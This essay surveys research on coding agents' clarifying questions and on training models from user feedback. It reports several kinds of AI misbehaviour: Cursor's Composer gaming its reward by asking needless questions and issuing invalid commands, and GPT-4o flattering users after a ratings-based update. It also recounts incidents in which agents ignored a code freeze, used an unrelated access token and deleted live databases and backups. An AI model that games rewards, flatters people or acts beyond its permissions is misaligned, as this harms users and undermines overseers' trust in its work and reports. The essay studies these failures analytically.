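Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were about a vague request. If that share also held on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked about a vague request in about 2% of those turns. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed, so a developer who treated every interruption as a complaint would train on some wrong labels.

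Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude Code presents a plan before changing anything, may also affect how often it asks. Complex tasks probably also have more steps per turn, which give Claude more chances to ask. To judge the timing, Anthropic would need to know what would have happened without each question, which logs don't record.

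Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, even though experienced users were more likely to let Claude Code act without approving each step. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic keeps these sessions private, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and got a different result. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users objected to the agent's work in about 46% of their messages.

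The two studies may disagree partly because they count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarifying question is a call to Claude Code's dedicated question tool, so they may have missed questions it asked in ordinary text. Anthropic's count includes requests for test results and login details. The users also differed, since about 16% of the public sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. It is therefore unclear whether Claude Code usually asks questions more often than people interrupt it.

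The public logs suggest that people are most willing to step in when the agent has just presented a plan. Of the turns that users interrupted, 14.7% ended just after the agent finished a plan, although finishing a plan accounts for only 0.1% of the agents' actions. People apparently read the plan and objected before the agent changed any code, which is some support for stating assumptions early.

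Clearer instructions are also associated with better results, though the evidence is indirect. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated users' expertise in about 400,000 sessions, based partly on how precisely they framed their directions. Novices' sessions succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate and higher levels. But experts also check the work better and recover from errors more easily, so precise instructions can't explain the whole difference. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

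### A model that learned to ask

An agent may ask a question for reasons other than an unclear request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs it through a set of tests, and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

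Cursor measured the gains with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and the first two measure users' reactions rather than whether the code was right.

Users sometimes keep code they should have rejected. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote virtually all the code, and 55.9% when they shared the writing with it. Yet an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the code agents wrote almost alone. Users may have kept more of that code because they checked it less. If so, rewarding agents for edits that users keep would also reward mistakes that nobody caught.

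In another failure of Composer's training, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

A simple version of such a reward shows why. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1, an edit that the user rejects loses 1, and a question earns 0. If the user will keep the edit with probability p, making it is worth

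p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so the model does better by asking whenever p is below 0.5. This is true even if the request is perfectly clear and the task is merely difficult, in which case the user's answer won't help. After the answer, the model faces the same choice and can ask again. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive never reversed, and that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if they had left it alone.

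They noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stabilise it, but they don't give the new formula. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 for each question would make asking worthwhile only when p is below 0.4. The model would ask less, but it still couldn't tell an unclear request from a hard one. A reward based on how much the answer helps, like the one in CIGAsk, addresses that problem more directly.

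Composer had found a second way to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch in live training than in a simulation, because real users want to get things done and will object. That seems right for a model that stops writing code, but users may not object to bad behaviour they enjoy.

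### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

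The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model had a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

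More ratings would not have prevented this, because a shared liking for flattery is a systematic error. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 5 points, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 10. If the ratings have weight w in the total, training favours flattery when

10w > 5(1 − w)

so when w is above one third, however many ratings OpenAI collects. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to reduce the weight of the ratings or add a signal that doesn't share their bias.

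The A/B test had the same weakness as the training because it also relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do well on all of these. OpenAI also had a small amount of good evidence from expert testers, who knew how the model was supposed to behave and had spent a lot of time with it, but it went with the larger amount of biased evidence.

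OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not help someone who stays pleased with bad advice. For those cases, OpenAI would also need to know how the advice turned out, as in the shopping chatbot experiment.

It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's public account doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It is plausible, since models in experiments with simulated users learned to manipulate those users for good ratings.

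### What people's next messages reveal

Few people click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but many react to a response in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied these reactions in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. People contributed their conversations to WildChat in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, while the LMSYS conversations come from a website where people compare models.

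The researchers labelled just over 100 conversations by hand. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. Users rephrased their requests, pointed out mistakes or asked for something the answer had left out. Refusals made up less than 3% of the models' replies, so they explain few of the complaints.

Praise was rare and did not always mean the answer was good. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people trying to get a model to break its rules, who praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded all praised answers would therefore reward some that broke the rules. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, so praise can mean different things on different websites.

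Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write new answers to the original requests, with or without the user's complaint. They trained two small models on these answers, using 20,000 conversations. They then tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat, where higher is better.

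| Training data | Vicuna-7B: MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B: WildBench | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints produced the best scores on MT-Bench but, of the three kinds of training, the worst on WildBench. One of the researchers' explanations is that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, and a model that has learned to guess what people left unsaid may follow such requests less closely.

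This could happen in the folder example, where someone asks an agent to list the old reports, gets a list, and replies "just the ones from before the audit". The reply is useful in that conversation, but if a developer trains the model to give the shorter list in response to the first message, the model learns to assume an audit that most people never had. The reply may be new information that no model could have guessed, rather than a complaint, so the right lesson might have been to ask which reports the person wanted.

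Another of their results fits this explanation. On LMSYS, a reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint higher than an answer written from the request alone 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than even.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. When they checked it against conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 36% of the messages that did. Some of the training data therefore came from conversations where nobody had complained, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

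### Misunderstanding and disobedience

When a person objects to what an agent did, the agent may have misread the instruction or disobeyed a clear one. A clarifying question can prevent a misunderstanding but does little about disobedience.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to separate broken instructions from misread intent. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for cases in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 cases with good evidence. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these cases and misread the developer's intent in 27%. In one misreading, the developer wanted separate pages that users could move between, but the agent built a single page that kept loading as users scrolled. The broken constraints included requests to stop asking for confirmation, so an agent can also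 disobey a developer by asking a question.

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important. About 12% of all cases therefore combined an incomplete instruction with a wrong guess, the failure that most benchmarks of clarifying questions test. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers' objections became less frequent overall, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them.

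These proportions are rough. GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts about the cause of a problem only 72% of the time, and in 27% of cases it could not determine the cause. The count also includes only problems that developers complained about in writing, so it leaves out any misread request that the developer never noticed. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small mistake they can fix themselves, so the logs probably exaggerate the share of disobedience.

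About 90% of the cases wasted effort or reduced trust without damaging anything. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent that went beyond its permissions. News reports overrepresent serious damage, because a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a slightly wrong web page. Companies also choose which failures to disclose. Cursor and OpenAI described failures they had already fixed, and outsiders can't tell how many others they found and kept private.

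Most of the best-known incidents involve more than an AI system misreading a person's instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. The user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had put a freeze on all changes, and by his account the agent disobeyed the freeze rather than misread it.

In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to copy some files, fix the copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the originals. When Claude Code cleaned up the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in less than two minutes. It apparently understood the instruction but not how the file system worked.

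In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, gave a routine task to Cursor's agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6. The task was in a test environment, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). When a login detail didn't match, the agent took an access token from an unrelated file instead of asking, and deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

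Published accounts give different causes for the deletion. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes it to a misinterpreted task. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, emphasises that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. The agent may have both misjudged what its command would delete and broken a rule that would have prevented the damage.

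The evidence for what the agent assumed comes largely from its own account. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had assumed the wrong environment, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. This account is weak evidence because a language model can write a convincing explanation of a mistake without a reliable record of what caused it.

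Crane's request seems to have been clear, so asking what it meant would probably not have saved the database, though asking whether to run the deletion might have. Protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement is safer still. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes after he asked it to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware covered the incident in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got the files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the backups along with the database.
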